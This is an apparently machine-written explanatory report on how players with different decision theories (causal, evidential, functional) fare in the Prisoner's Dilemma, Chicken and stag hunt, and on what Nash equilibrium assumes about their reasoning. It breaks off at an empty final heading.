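# Playing games against agents who decide differently: cooperation, threats and equilibrium without shared reasoning

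## What does it mean to face a player with an unfamiliar decision procedure?

Game theory studies choices whose results depend partly on what other people choose. A player usually needs some idea of what the others will do, and the standard way to get one is to assume that they are rational in the same sense as oneself and to reason from their position. Decision theory studies what makes a choice rational, and decision theorists have never agreed on one answer. Two competent people with the same information about a game can therefore act differently because they follow different decision procedures, which are rules for turning beliefs and preferences into a choice. Asking what one would do in the other player's position may then give the wrong prediction.

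The Prisoner's Dilemma is the smallest game in which this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles with this structure at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and that Albert Tucker added the story and the name. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, and each must confess or stay silent without knowing what the other does. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. This report uses the payoffs below throughout, with Row's listed first.

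| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does (3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, 1 rather than 0 against a defector). Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

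Suppose a player faces four opponents, for one round each and with no communication. The first is an exact copy of the player in an identical room. The second is a stranger who learned the same decision theory elsewhere but whose mind is otherwise quite different. The third is a causal decision theorist, who weighs acts only by what they bring about. The fourth is a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, which counts as its move. The payoff table is the same in all four games. Decision theories disagree about whether the change of opponent should affect the player's choice.

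### Causal, evidential and logical theories

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a player chooses the act with the best causal effects. The calculation holds fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the other player's simultaneous choice. If q is the probability that the opponent cooperates, a causal player expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so the causal player defects against all four opponents. *Decision Theories*, a primer on the discussion site Less Wrong, notes that a causal agent defects even against its own copy, and even if it can prove that the two decisions will be identical.

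Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the highest expected value conditional on choosing it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes this as choosing the act with the best "news value". An evidential player lets the probability that its opponent cooperates depend on its own act. This probability is p if the player cooperates and r if it defects, so cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2r. Against the exact copy, which always matches the player's act, p is 1 and r is 0, so the player cooperates for 2 rather than 1. Against the rock, p and r are both 1, so the player defects for 3 rather than 2.

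An agent that uses a logical decision theory chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Timeless decision theory (TDT), in the primer's admittedly rough description, treats the decision as the cause of both one's own act and other agents' valid predictions of it. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, looks for the policy that would do best on average across all possible versions of oneself. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduces the most recent of the three, functional decision theory (FDT), with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason in the same way. An FDT agent concludes that both twins will make the same choice, so it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and cooperates. The same agent defects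 against the rock and collects 3, because the rock's behaviour does not depend on the agent's reasoning.

Agents that use EDT or a logical theory are noncausal agents, since they may take account of noncausal links between their own choice and another agent's. They differ in which links they count. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, they give the same answer to the same sum because they compute the same function. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. An FDT agent takes account of the shared function but disregards mere correlation, whereas a standard EDT agent takes account of any correlation that its own act would reveal. In the usual example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The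 FDT agent smokes, but the standard EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

MacDermott and colleagues express the three theories in formulas that differ very little. With U for utility and D for the decision, an evidential agent maximises E[U | D = d], an ordinary conditional expectation. A causal agent maximises E[U | do(D = d)], where "do" is Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. Both agents also condition on anything they have observed. An FDT agent maximises E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)] without conditioning on observations, where D̃ is the rule behind the decision. A change to the rule applies everywhere else the same rule is used.

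Philosophers still dispute whether it is rational to cooperate with the copy. Causalists say it is not, because the player's choice has no causal effect on what the copy does. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a thousand dollars in an open one. People who leave the thousand nearly always end up richer, and causalists reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. That reply is weaker in the twin case, where the player faces only another player and nobody is rewarding a way of thinking. On the other side, FDT requires an agent evaluating an option to imagine its own function giving an output that may be logically impossible for it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning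 the theory's main drawback, and MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would learn the relevant facts from observation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still counts EDT and CDT as the two particularly influential schools.

Exact copies are rare among people but less rare among programs. MacDermott and colleagues mention that others can duplicate an AI system's code or weights. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a language model that became more favorable to causal decision theory after training in these dilemmas.

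Two of the four opponents remain. A noncausal player that knows it is facing a causal decision theorist also knows that its opponent will defect, so it defects too and gets 1 rather than 0. The stranger who shares the player's theory is a harder case. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes the view that one should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent, which Douglas Hofstadter named superrationality. Perhaps sharing a theory is similarity enough, even if each player arrived at it separately. But people who learned the same theory from different teachers can apply it differently, and how much similarity is enough is a separate problem.

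### Players who are alien to each other

Two players are alien to one another when neither can use its own reasoning as a guide to what the other will do. "Alien" is a convenient label here, not a technical term in decision theory, and it describes a relation between players rather than a trait of a single agent. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal decision theorist is alien to a noncausal agent deciding whether to cooperate, but familiar to another causal decision theorist.

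Unfamiliarity comes in degrees, partly because a player's own reasoning can be a better or worse guide to the other's choices, and partly because it can be a guide in some problems but not in others. Yudkowsky and Soares note that CDT, EDT and FDT give the same advice in simple settings, where nothing correlates with an agent's act except what the act causes. A CDT player and an FDT player could interact in such settings for years without noticing any difference, and then disagree about a game in which each has to predict the other.

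A player with an unfamiliar decision procedure can still be predictable. The rock does not reason at all, but its move is written on it. A noncausal player can predict a causal opponent's move in the Prisoner's Dilemma with complete confidence, provided that it reasons from the opponent's rule rather than its own. If it mistakes the causal opponent for another noncausal player, it expects the opponent to reach the same conclusion it does, so it cooperates and gets 0.

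A player's values are separate from its decision procedure. The primer on Less Wrong imagines a writer and an illustrator who have agreed on a compromise for a scene. Each likes its own version best, then the compromise, then a muddle, and the partner's version least, so each is tempted to change the scene in secret. Their clashing tastes make this a Prisoner's Dilemma. But they may still decide in exactly the same way, and if both follow FDT and both know it, they can use the twins' argument for cooperating. Conversely, two gamblers who care only about their own winnings have the same kind of values but may have decision procedures unfamiliar to each other.

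Not knowing how another player decides is a different problem from not knowing the payoffs, and it can remain even when both players know every payoff. Suppose that Column's reward for defecting alone falls from 3 to 1.5, that Row's payoffs stay the same, and that both players know this. Column now does best by matching Row, getting 2 rather than 1.5 if Row cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if Row defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the name "common knowledge PD" for games like this and argues that both players will still defect, because defection dominates for Row, and Column knows that Row is rational and so expects Row to defect. The argument takes "rational" to mean that Row follows dominance. If Row is instead an evential player who believes that the two choices are correlated, Row may well cooperate, and then Column should cooperate too.

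Having an unfamiliar decision procedure also differs from making mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that when one of two calculators may err, because of a faulty circuit or a cosmic ray, the inference from one display to the other is weaker but still holds some force. Similarly, a player who shares another's procedure but sometimes errs is a noisy version of that player. A player with an unfamiliar procedure may make no mistakes by the standard of its own theory. For example, a player who follows causal decision theory and defects against its copy has not miscalculated, so more practice at calculating would not lead it to cooperate.

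Two noncausal agents can also be alien to one another. David Hume described two farmers who would both gain by helping with each other's harvest. Ada must decide today whether to help Ben, and tomorrow Ben, having seen what she did, decides whether to help her. Their payoffs are those in the table, with helping as cooperation. If Ben follows EDT and Ada has helped him, he already knows that she helped, so he defects and gets 3 rather than 2. If Ben follows FDT and Ada can work out his policy in advance, he returns her help, because a policy of not returning it would have led her to defect and left him with 1. Suppose Ada follows FDT and Ben follows EDT. If she assumes he decides as she does, she expects him to return her help, so she helps him and gets 0. If instead Ada follows EDT and Ben follows FDT, the same assumption leads her to expect nothing in return, so she refuses to help. They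 then get 1 each, but would have got 2 each if she had predicted Ben correctly.

Causal players can also be unfamiliar to each other, because CDT requires a probability for the other player's move but does not supply one. In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (2024) sets the payoffs at 5 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare; if they split up, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two principles for a hunter who has no idea what the partner will do. Indifference treats both moves as equally likely, which makes stag worth 2.5 and hare 2, so the hunter chooses stag. Maximin compares only the worst outcome of each act. In both cases that outcome occurs when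 the partner hunts hare, and then stag pays 0 and hare pays 1, so the hunter chooses hare. A causal player who is certain that the partner will hunt hare makes the same choice. If a hunter who reasons by indifference is paired with one who expects the worst, the first gets nothing. Both treat the partner's choice as fixed, as CDT requires, and neither could have predicted the other's move by asking what it would do itself.

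### Prediction in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken

How much this matters to a player depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal player needs to know only its own payoffs and nothing about its opponent, because its payoff from defecting is 1 higher than from cooperating at every value of q. Only noncausal players need to ask how their opponent decides, since only their choice may depend on the answer.

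Chicken offers no such protection. Two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road, and each must swerve or keep straight. A driver does best by keeping straight while the other swerves, next best if both swerve, worse by swerving alone and losing face, and worst if both keep straight and crash. Neither act dominates, because a causal driver should keep straight if sure that the other will swerve, and swerve if sure that the other will keep straight. A driver who is unsure should keep straight only if the other is likely enough to swerve, and how likely that must be depends on how bad the crash is compared with the other results. The game has one equilibrium in which the first driver swerves and the second keeps straight, and another with the roles reversed, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one rather than the other.

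The four opponents look different in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A rock on the accelerator is still easy to deal with, because every theory recommends swerving. A noncausal driver facing an exact copy that always matches its move can expect only a double swerve or a crash, so it swerves. A causal driver facing its copy has to assign a probability to the copy's move and act on that. The causal decision theorist changes most as an opponent. Knowing that it followed CDT was enough to predict its move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken its best move depends on what it expects from the driver trying to predict it.

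## What does equilibrium analysis assume about how the players reason?

A driver in Chicken needs to know how likely the other driver is to swerve, which can't be worked out from the payoffs alone. Game theorists call the probabilities a player assigns to the other players' moves its conjecture. An act is a best response to a conjecture if no other act has a higher expected payoff under it. Game theory has several ways to narrow down the conjectures a player may hold, and each assumes something about how the other player thinks.

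### Rationalizability

The weakest assumption is that each player chooses a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out in 1984 which acts fit this assumption, and these acts are called rationalizable. In a two-player game, one can find them by removing every act that does worse than some other act (or some random mixture of acts) against every move of the opponent, then repeating this on the smaller game until no more acts can be removed.

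The game below is part of an example from *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026). Row's payoffs come first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Centre** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row's payoff from Bottom is 1 higher than from Centre in every column, so a rational Row never plays Centre. In the two remaining rows, Left gives Column a payoff of 3, which is more than Middle or Right gives, so Column plays Left. Against Left, Row prefers Top. Each step needs one more layer of knowledge than the last. Column can ignore Centre only if it knows that Row is rational, and Row can count on Left only if it knows both that Column is rational and that Column knows Row is rational.

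Elimination leaves only defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken it removes nothing, because each act is a best response to some belief about what the other player will do. Two drivers can both be rational, and have common knowledge that they are, and still crash because each expected the other to swerve.

### The conditions for Nash equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium the players' expectations also have to fit together. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) sets out what players would have to know for this to happen. It starts with a simple case in which each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Their choices then form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. No player needs to know that any other is rational. In one of the paper's examples, two players settle on an equilibrium with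 a payoff of 1 each, though they could have had 2 each. Each is certain of what the other will do but thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is irrational.

Players seldom know in advance what the others will do, so the main results concern their conjectures about one another's acts. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to a player's acts. Here the player makes one definite choice, and the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about it. A player "knows" something if they give it probability 1. Something is mutually known if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others do.

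For two players, the theorem has three conditions:

- the players mutually know the payoffs of both;
- they mutually know that both are rational;
- they mutually know both conjectures.

The two conjectures then form a Nash equilibrium. To prove this, we can call the players Rowena and Colin. Colin knows Rowena's payoffs, her conjecture about him and that she is rational, so any act he thinks she might choose must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, as an equilibrium in mixed strategies requires.

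With three or more players, payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the conjectures must be common knowledge and the players must have a common prior. This means that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Under these conditions, all the other players hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

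An example of Aumann and Brandenburger's shows how rational players can depart from Nash equilibrium without the common prior. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wins 1 if they match, and Colin wins 1 if they do not. A third player, Matt, chooses West, which pays him 3 if they match and nothing otherwise, or East, which always pays him 2. Rowena and Colin each think the other is equally likely to choose heads or tails, and Matt thinks the same of each of them. But Matt also thinks they will match with probability 3/4, so he values West at 2.25 and chooses it. All of this can be common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality. In a Nash equilibrium, however, Rowena and Colin choose independently and match half the time, so West is worth only 1.5 and Matt would choose East. His choice of West comes from his belief that their choices are correlated, not from a miscalculation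 or from information the others lack.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. They are still demanding, and Aumann and Brandenburger ask whether a player can ever know what another thinks. Their example is a woman buying a car. She knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, so she knows his conjecture about her. They do not want to make too much of this example, which works because she belongs to a large population of customers whose habits someone has recorded. A player who meets a decision procedure for the first time has no such record.

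### Beliefs that stay fixed when the act changes

The word "rational" in these theorems has a particular meaning. Suppose that a player chooses act a, and write g for its payoff function and X for the others' acts. Aumann and Brandenburger count the player as rational if

E[g(a, X)] ≥ E[g(b, X)] for every alternative act b,

where X has the same probabilities on both sides. These are the player's actual probabilities, given everything it knows, including that it is choosing a. They do not change when the player considers b instead. This is how a causal decision theorist evaluates acts.

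An evidential player that cooperates with its exact copy fails the test. Having chosen to cooperate, it is certain that the copy cooperates too, and defecting against a copy that certainly cooperates would yield 3, more than cooperating does. Two evidential twins who cooperate may know each other's payoffs and conjectures perfectly, but neither is rational by this definition, so the theorem does not apply to them. The rest of the framework can still describe the twins. Aumann and Brandenburger stress that it records what players do and believe, without claiming that they act as they do because of their beliefs.

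The post *Two Notions of Best Response* calls an act that passes this kind of test a causal best response. An evidential best response is an act with the highest expected payoff when the player conditions on each act in turn. The two agree if the others' moves have the same probabilities whichever act the player conditions on, which the post calls subjective independence. The choice of definition therefore doesn't matter when players see no link between their choices. When a player does see a link, using the standard definition means assuming the causal view, which decision theorists still dispute.

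Some equilibrium concepts allow links between choices but keep the causal test. Suppose a mediator in Chicken tosses a coin and privately tells one driver to swerve and the other to keep straight. The driver told to swerve infers that the other will keep straight, so it does best to obey. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs may depend on the advice it receives. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) compares correlated equilibrium with rationalizability and Nash equilibrium. All three are compatible with common knowledge of rationality, but rationalizability needs no common prior, correlated equilibrium needs one, and Nash equilibrium needs one in which the players' strategies are independent.

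In each case a player updates its beliefs on its own strategy, then checks whether any alternative would do better given those beliefs. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test whatever a mediator recommends, because defection dominates it. In Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, players instead evaluate each act by its expected payoff conditional on that act.

### The stag hunt

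Equilibrium analysis may not predict what two causal players will do, even if they satisfy every condition. The stag hunt is an example if we change the payoffs. Two hunters who both hunt stag now get 4 each. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is better only if p is above 3/4. If each hunter is certain that the other will hunt stag, both are right to hunt stag, and the same holds for hare, which gives two equilibria. In a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies, each hunter gives the other a probability of exactly 3/4 of hunting stag, so neither choice is better.

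Thinking harder about the partner's thoughts does not help a hunter choose between stag and hare. Row should hunt stag if Column is likely enough to do so, and Column will do so if it thinks Row is likely enough to, which depends on what Column thinks Row expects. A hunter can consistently assume "stag" at every level of this regress, or "hare" at every level. The conditions for equilibrium hold in both cases because they include knowledge of the conjectures. They assume that each hunter already has the right probability for the other's choice, which has to come from a theory of the other player.

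Several such theories exist, and they disagree. A hunter who applies the principle of indifference sets p at 1/2 and hunts hare, although the same principle favoured stag under the earlier payoffs. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) discusses another approach, level-k thinking, among others. A level-0 player does not think strategically, and a player at any higher level responds to a player one level below. Studies suggest that people rarely go beyond level 2. In the stag hunt, the answer depends entirely on what level-0 hunters do. Every higher level hunts stag if level-0 hunters go for stag more than three times in four, and hare if they do so less often.

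Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, considers players who know that each other's beliefs will turn out to be correct. A hunter who knows this can reason that its partner will foresee its choice and match it. The choice is then between 4 for stag and 3 for hare, so both hunt stag. But Ismail proves that the assumption leads to contradictions in other games. Suppose two people want to meet but prefer different places. Each reasons that the other will correctly foresee its choice and follow, so each goes to its own favourite place, and at least one of them was wrong about the other. The contradiction arises because each player treats the other's move as varying with its own, since the other's forecast is accurate, but must also choose a best response to a fixed belief. Ismail finds that these two ways of reasoning agree in two-player zero-sum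 games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

### Treating an unfamiliar opponent as a type

In 1967–68, John Harsanyi introduced the standard method for modelling a player who is uncertain about its opponent, for games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. Each player has a type, known only to itself, which fixes its payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types. A strategy specifies an act for each possible type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type's act is a best response, given its beliefs about which types it may be facing and what they would do. Those beliefs all come from one common prior. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes this as if chance had drawn the players from populations whose proportions of types everyone knows.

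An odd opponent can then become one more type. Suppose that a fraction e of hunters always go after hare, and that everyone knows e. If all the other hunters go after stag, stag is worth 4(1 − e) to each of them, which is at least 3 as long as e is no more than 1/4. Stag hunting among the ordinary hunters is then an equilibrium. If e is larger, it is not. (Universal hare hunting remains an equilibrium whatever e is, so adding the type does not solve the earlier problem.)

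It matters that the players share the same value of e, the fraction of hunters who always hunt hare. Suppose Row believes this fraction is one tenth, Column believes it is three tenths, and both assume that all other hunters hunt stag. Row values stag at 3.6 and hunts it. Column values stag at 2.8, less than the value of hare, and hunts hare. Row gets nothing, even though both players calculated correctly and neither is a hunter who always hunts hare.

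A noncausal agent is harder to fit into this scheme than a stubborn hare hunter. Every type in a Bayesian equilibrium chooses a causal best response, so a modeller who wants a type that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma usually has to change its payoffs, for instance by making mutual cooperation worth 4 to it instead of 2. That type would cooperate with anyone it expected to cooperate, including the rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because it would get only 3 by defecting. A noncausal agent defects against the rock. The modeller could instead add a type that always cooperates, but it would also cooperate with the rock. To model an agent that cooperates with some players but defects against the rock, one has to describe how it decides.

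Even if someone solves this problem and lists the types with their decision procedures, the players still need a prior over the list. A prior over car buyers or insurance customers could come from records. It is less clear what population a stranger's decision procedure comes from, or whether anyone has data on that population. Ismail observes that nobody knows how players would arrive at a common prior before they play. Banks and colleagues call the common-prior assumption unrealistic, particularly in security, where adversaries hide what they believe.

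Players with different decision theories may also lack a common prior over procedures. A common prior requires every difference of opinion to come from a difference in information, but a causalist and an evidentialist with the same information may each expect most careful thinkers to end up sharing their own decision theory. Bonanno's (2015) textbook also calls the common-prior condition "like-mindedness", which players who are alien to each other may not have.

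### Kadane and Larkey's proposal

In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey suggested doing without equilibrium altogether. They took the subjective view of probability, on which a probability expresses a person's own degree of belief. On their proposal, a player forms its own probabilities for the opponent's moves and then maximises expected utility, as it would if it were uncertain about the weather. *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998) adds an important part of their argument, that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines how a player should arrive at those probabilities. Whether the opponent is rational, or takes the player to be rational, is an empirical question.

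On this view, some familiar distinctions, such as the one between zero-sum games and others, lose their importance. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly matters more, which makes sense if they have to base their beliefs about an opponent on evidence, since earlier rounds provide some. Players who learn this way may still not reach equilibrium.

Harsanyi replied in the same issue of *Management Science*. His *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* argues that Kadane and Larkey discard the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Solution concepts such as Nash equilibrium are meant to derive what follows from that information. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

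Harsanyi is right that such information can be valuable. In the game with Top, Centre and Bottom, it settles what both players will do, so a player who spread its probabilities evenly over the opponent's acts would be wasting it. In the stag hunt, however, the same information leaves p anywhere between 0 and 1. When the players have different decision theories, it is also unclear what the information is. Liu and Xiong (2017), in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities*, quote a remark by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that "rational" means different things in different theories. If Row is an evidentialist and truthfully tells Column that it is rational, Column may wrongly conclude that Row will defect against its twin.

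Liu and Xiong also use the centipede game to show how an assumption of common rationality can conflict with evidence. Two players take turns for up to 100 rounds, and each may end the game by going down or continue it by going across. The player with the last turn prefers to go down. Expecting this, the other player prefers to go down one turn earlier. Repeating the argument back to the first move implies that the first player ends the game immediately. By the same backward induction, a player who reaches round 66 should still go down, because the opponent would do so next. But the players have already gone across 65 times, which should never happen if both reason this way. The opponent has either made a long series of mistakes or does not reason as the theory assumes. A player who relied on its own beliefs could take the second possibility seriously and go across again.

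Kadane and Larkey's proposal has drawbacks too. Nau (2011) notes in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games* that subjective probability theory allows any internally consistent beliefs. One hunter may set p at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and each can use the theory to choose an act, but the theory gives them no way to judge which value is sensible. The proposal also assumes something about how the player decides, though not about how the opponent does, since an evidential player would need probabilities that vary with its own act.

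Adversarial risk analysis, the subject of Banks and colleagues' overview, is a more developed method of the same kind. It is used to advise one player, the analyst, who models the opponent's thinking and then maximises expected utility against that model. The analyst may be uncertain about the results of each pair of acts and about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources. A third kind of uncertainty, called concept uncertainty, is about how the opponent makes decisions, which could be by seeking an equilibrium, choosing at random or following some other rule.

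A hunter using this method might assign probability 0.5 to a partner who aims for the equilibrium that is better for both, 0.2 to an evidential partner who thinks the two hunters' choices will match, and 0.3 to a cautious partner. The first two types hunt stag and the third hunts hare, so p is 0.7, stag is worth 2.8, and the hunter chooses hare. If the hunter moved 0.1 from the cautious type to either of the others, stag would be worth 3.2 and the hunter would switch. The method shows which opinion about the partner determines the choice, but it doesn't supply that opinion. Banks and colleagues admit that every version takes considerable effort, and they don't consider their criticisms fatal to game theory.

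### Equilibrium without mutual knowledge of rationality

The case for equilibrium play is strongest in zero-sum games. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in a finite two-player zero-sum game has a maximin strategy, which guarantees it a minimum average payoff, called the value of the game, however the opponent behaves. A player content with that guarantee does not need to know how its opponent thinks. But the guarantee explains only why equilibrium play is safe. A player who suspects that its opponent is naive might hope to do better by exploiting this, and the usual reply has been that the players know each other to be rational.

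In July 2026 Brandl and Brandt offered an argument that does not use this knowledge. They consider rules that pick out a set of plausible acts for each player, both in a given game and in every smaller game made by removing some of the acts. They impose two conditions:

- *Rationality*: a single belief about the opponent makes all of a player's plausible acts best responses.
- *Inheritance*: plausible acts remain plausible when implausible acts are removed.

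The rationality assumption applies to each player separately. It is stricter than the requirement behind rationalizability, which lets a player justify each act with a different belief. The inheritance assumption replaces the assumption, used in other analyses, that each player knows the other is rational.

Rowena and Colin's game of heads and tails shows how the conditions work together. Suppose a rule says that only heads is plausible for Rowena, who wants to match, and only tails for Colin. If we remove heads from Colin's options because it is implausible, then by inheritance heads is still plausible for Rowena. But Colin can now only play tails, so her only best response is tails, and the rule violates rationality. Any other rule that declares an act implausible fails for a similar reason. Both acts must therefore be plausible for both players, and both players use both acts in equilibrium.

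Brandl and Brandt prove that the same happens in almost all two-player zero-sum games, the exceptions being those with special coincidences among the payoffs. The plausible acts are exactly those played with positive probability in equilibrium. The theorem does not determine how often a player should choose each of them, so a player has some room to exploit a weak opponent, but only by using these acts. Both players must still understand that judgments of plausibility persist when implausible acts are removed, and an opponent with an unfamiliar way of thinking might not accept that.

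The proof requires the game and each smaller game to have exactly one equilibrium, which is normal when interests are opposed. Mixed-motive games, where interests partly conflict and partly coincide, may have several. The stag hunt has three, and the two conditions are compatible with each of them: only stag is plausible, only hare is plausible, or both are. Brandl and Brandt describe the choice between such equilibria as a matter of convention.

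In other mixed-motive games, no rule satisfies both conditions. In the earlier game with Top, Centre and Bottom, elimination led to Top and Left. We can replace Bottom with a new act that pays Row 4, 1 and 3 against Left, Middle and Right, and gives Column payoffs of 1, 3 and 0. Elimination then leads to Centre and Middle. Removing Bottom from the first game or the new act from the second leaves the same smaller game, in which Row has only Top and Centre. By inheritance, Left must be plausible for Column in this smaller game because of the first game, and Middle because of the second. Both would then have to be best responses to the same belief. They are equally good only if Column gives Top a probability of 2/5, but then each is worth 1.2 and Right is worth 1.4. A game that contains all four of Row's acts therefore has no acceptable rule, even though it has a single Nash equilibrium.

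The argument does cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed-motive game, because elimination solves it and every smaller version of it. The two conditions select mutual defection. Cooperating evidential twins violate the first condition, since no fixed belief about what the other twin will do makes cooperation a best response.

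## When is my own choice evidence about the other player's?

Evidential twins cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its own choice as nearly certain evidence of the other's. This evidence is weaker when the players are less alike. We can calculate from the payoffs used here how strong it must be to make cooperating worthwhile.

### The threshold for cooperation

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates if this one cooperates, and q the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. As before, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 1 + 2q. The player should cooperate only if 2p is greater than 1 + 2q, which means that

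p − q > 1/2.

The threshold is 1/2 because a player who cooperates always gives up 1 and gives the other player 2. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff only if the probability of receiving the 2 is higher by more than 1/2 when the player cooperates than when it defects.

Whether I should cooperate depends on the gap between p and q, the probabilities that the other player cooperates if I cooperate and if I defect, not on how cooperative they are overall. Against a stranger who cooperates 95% of the time whatever I do, p and q are both 0.95, so defecting has the higher expected payoff, 2.9 to 1.9. Against a wary opponent with p at 0.6 and q at 0.05, cooperating has the higher expected payoff, 1.2 to 1.1. A causal player holds the other's move fixed, which makes p equal to q, so it always defects.

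An evidential player and a player who follows functional decision theory may calculate different gaps from the same facts, because the functional player counts only correlation that comes from a shared procedure.

Players can be similar in different ways, and p and q depend on which applies. Suppose a player's opponent makes the same choice as it does with probability m, whatever that choice is. Then p is m and q is 1 − m, so the player should cooperate only if m is above 3/4. Alternatively, a player may think its opponent is an exact copy with probability s, and otherwise a stranger whose choice is unrelated to its own. The possibility of a stranger adds the same amount to p as to q, so p − q is s. The player should then cooperate if s is above 1/2, however often strangers cooperate.

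The post *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners dilemma* restates the condition for players who choose a probability of cooperating. Each player has a belief about how much the other's probability changes when its own changes. In an entangled equilibrium, no player expects to gain from a small change in its own strategy, given the changes it expects in the others' strategies. If players expect no such changes, this is a Nash equilibrium.

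Suppose a player raises its probability of cooperating by a small amount ε and expects the other's to rise by kε. It loses ε and gains 2kε, a net change of (2k − 1)ε, which is positive when k is greater than 1/2. If k is the same everywhere, k equals p − q, because going from certain defection to certain cooperation raises the other's probability by k. In the post's first example, k is 2/3 for both players, and the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. The post also sketches a proof that entangled equilibria always exist, but describes it as unverified and possibly untrue.

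### Five pairings

The threshold gives the result of five pairings, with Row's payoff first.

| Row | Column | Row's beliefs | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | p = q | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Noncausal | A copy of Row, as both know | p = 1, q = 0 | Both cooperate | 2, 2 |
| Noncausal | Causal, as Row knows | p = q = 0 | Both defect | 1, 1 |
| Noncausal | Causal, but Row takes it for a copy | p = 1, q = 0 | Only Row cooperates | 0, 3 |
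| Noncausal | Noncausal, but not similar enough | p = 0.4, q = 0 | Both defect | 1, 1 |

A noncausal agent's decision theory doesn't lower its payoff when it recognises a causal opponent, but the agent does worse if it mistakes that opponent for a copy. The opposite mistake can lower its payoff just as much, since two noncausal copies who each mistake the other for a causal player get 1 each instead of 2.

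The two dissimilar noncausal agents make no mistake when they defect. Each expects the other to defect if it defects, and thinks that cooperating would be matched with probability 0.4, so cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1. They may even know that they both accept the argument for cooperating with a copy. If that probability were 0.6, cooperating would be worth 1.2 and both would do it. The two cases differ only in how likely each agent thinks it is that its cooperation would be matched. Since neither agent cooperates in the first case, watching them defect would not show whether that belief was right.

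### Dependency equilibrium

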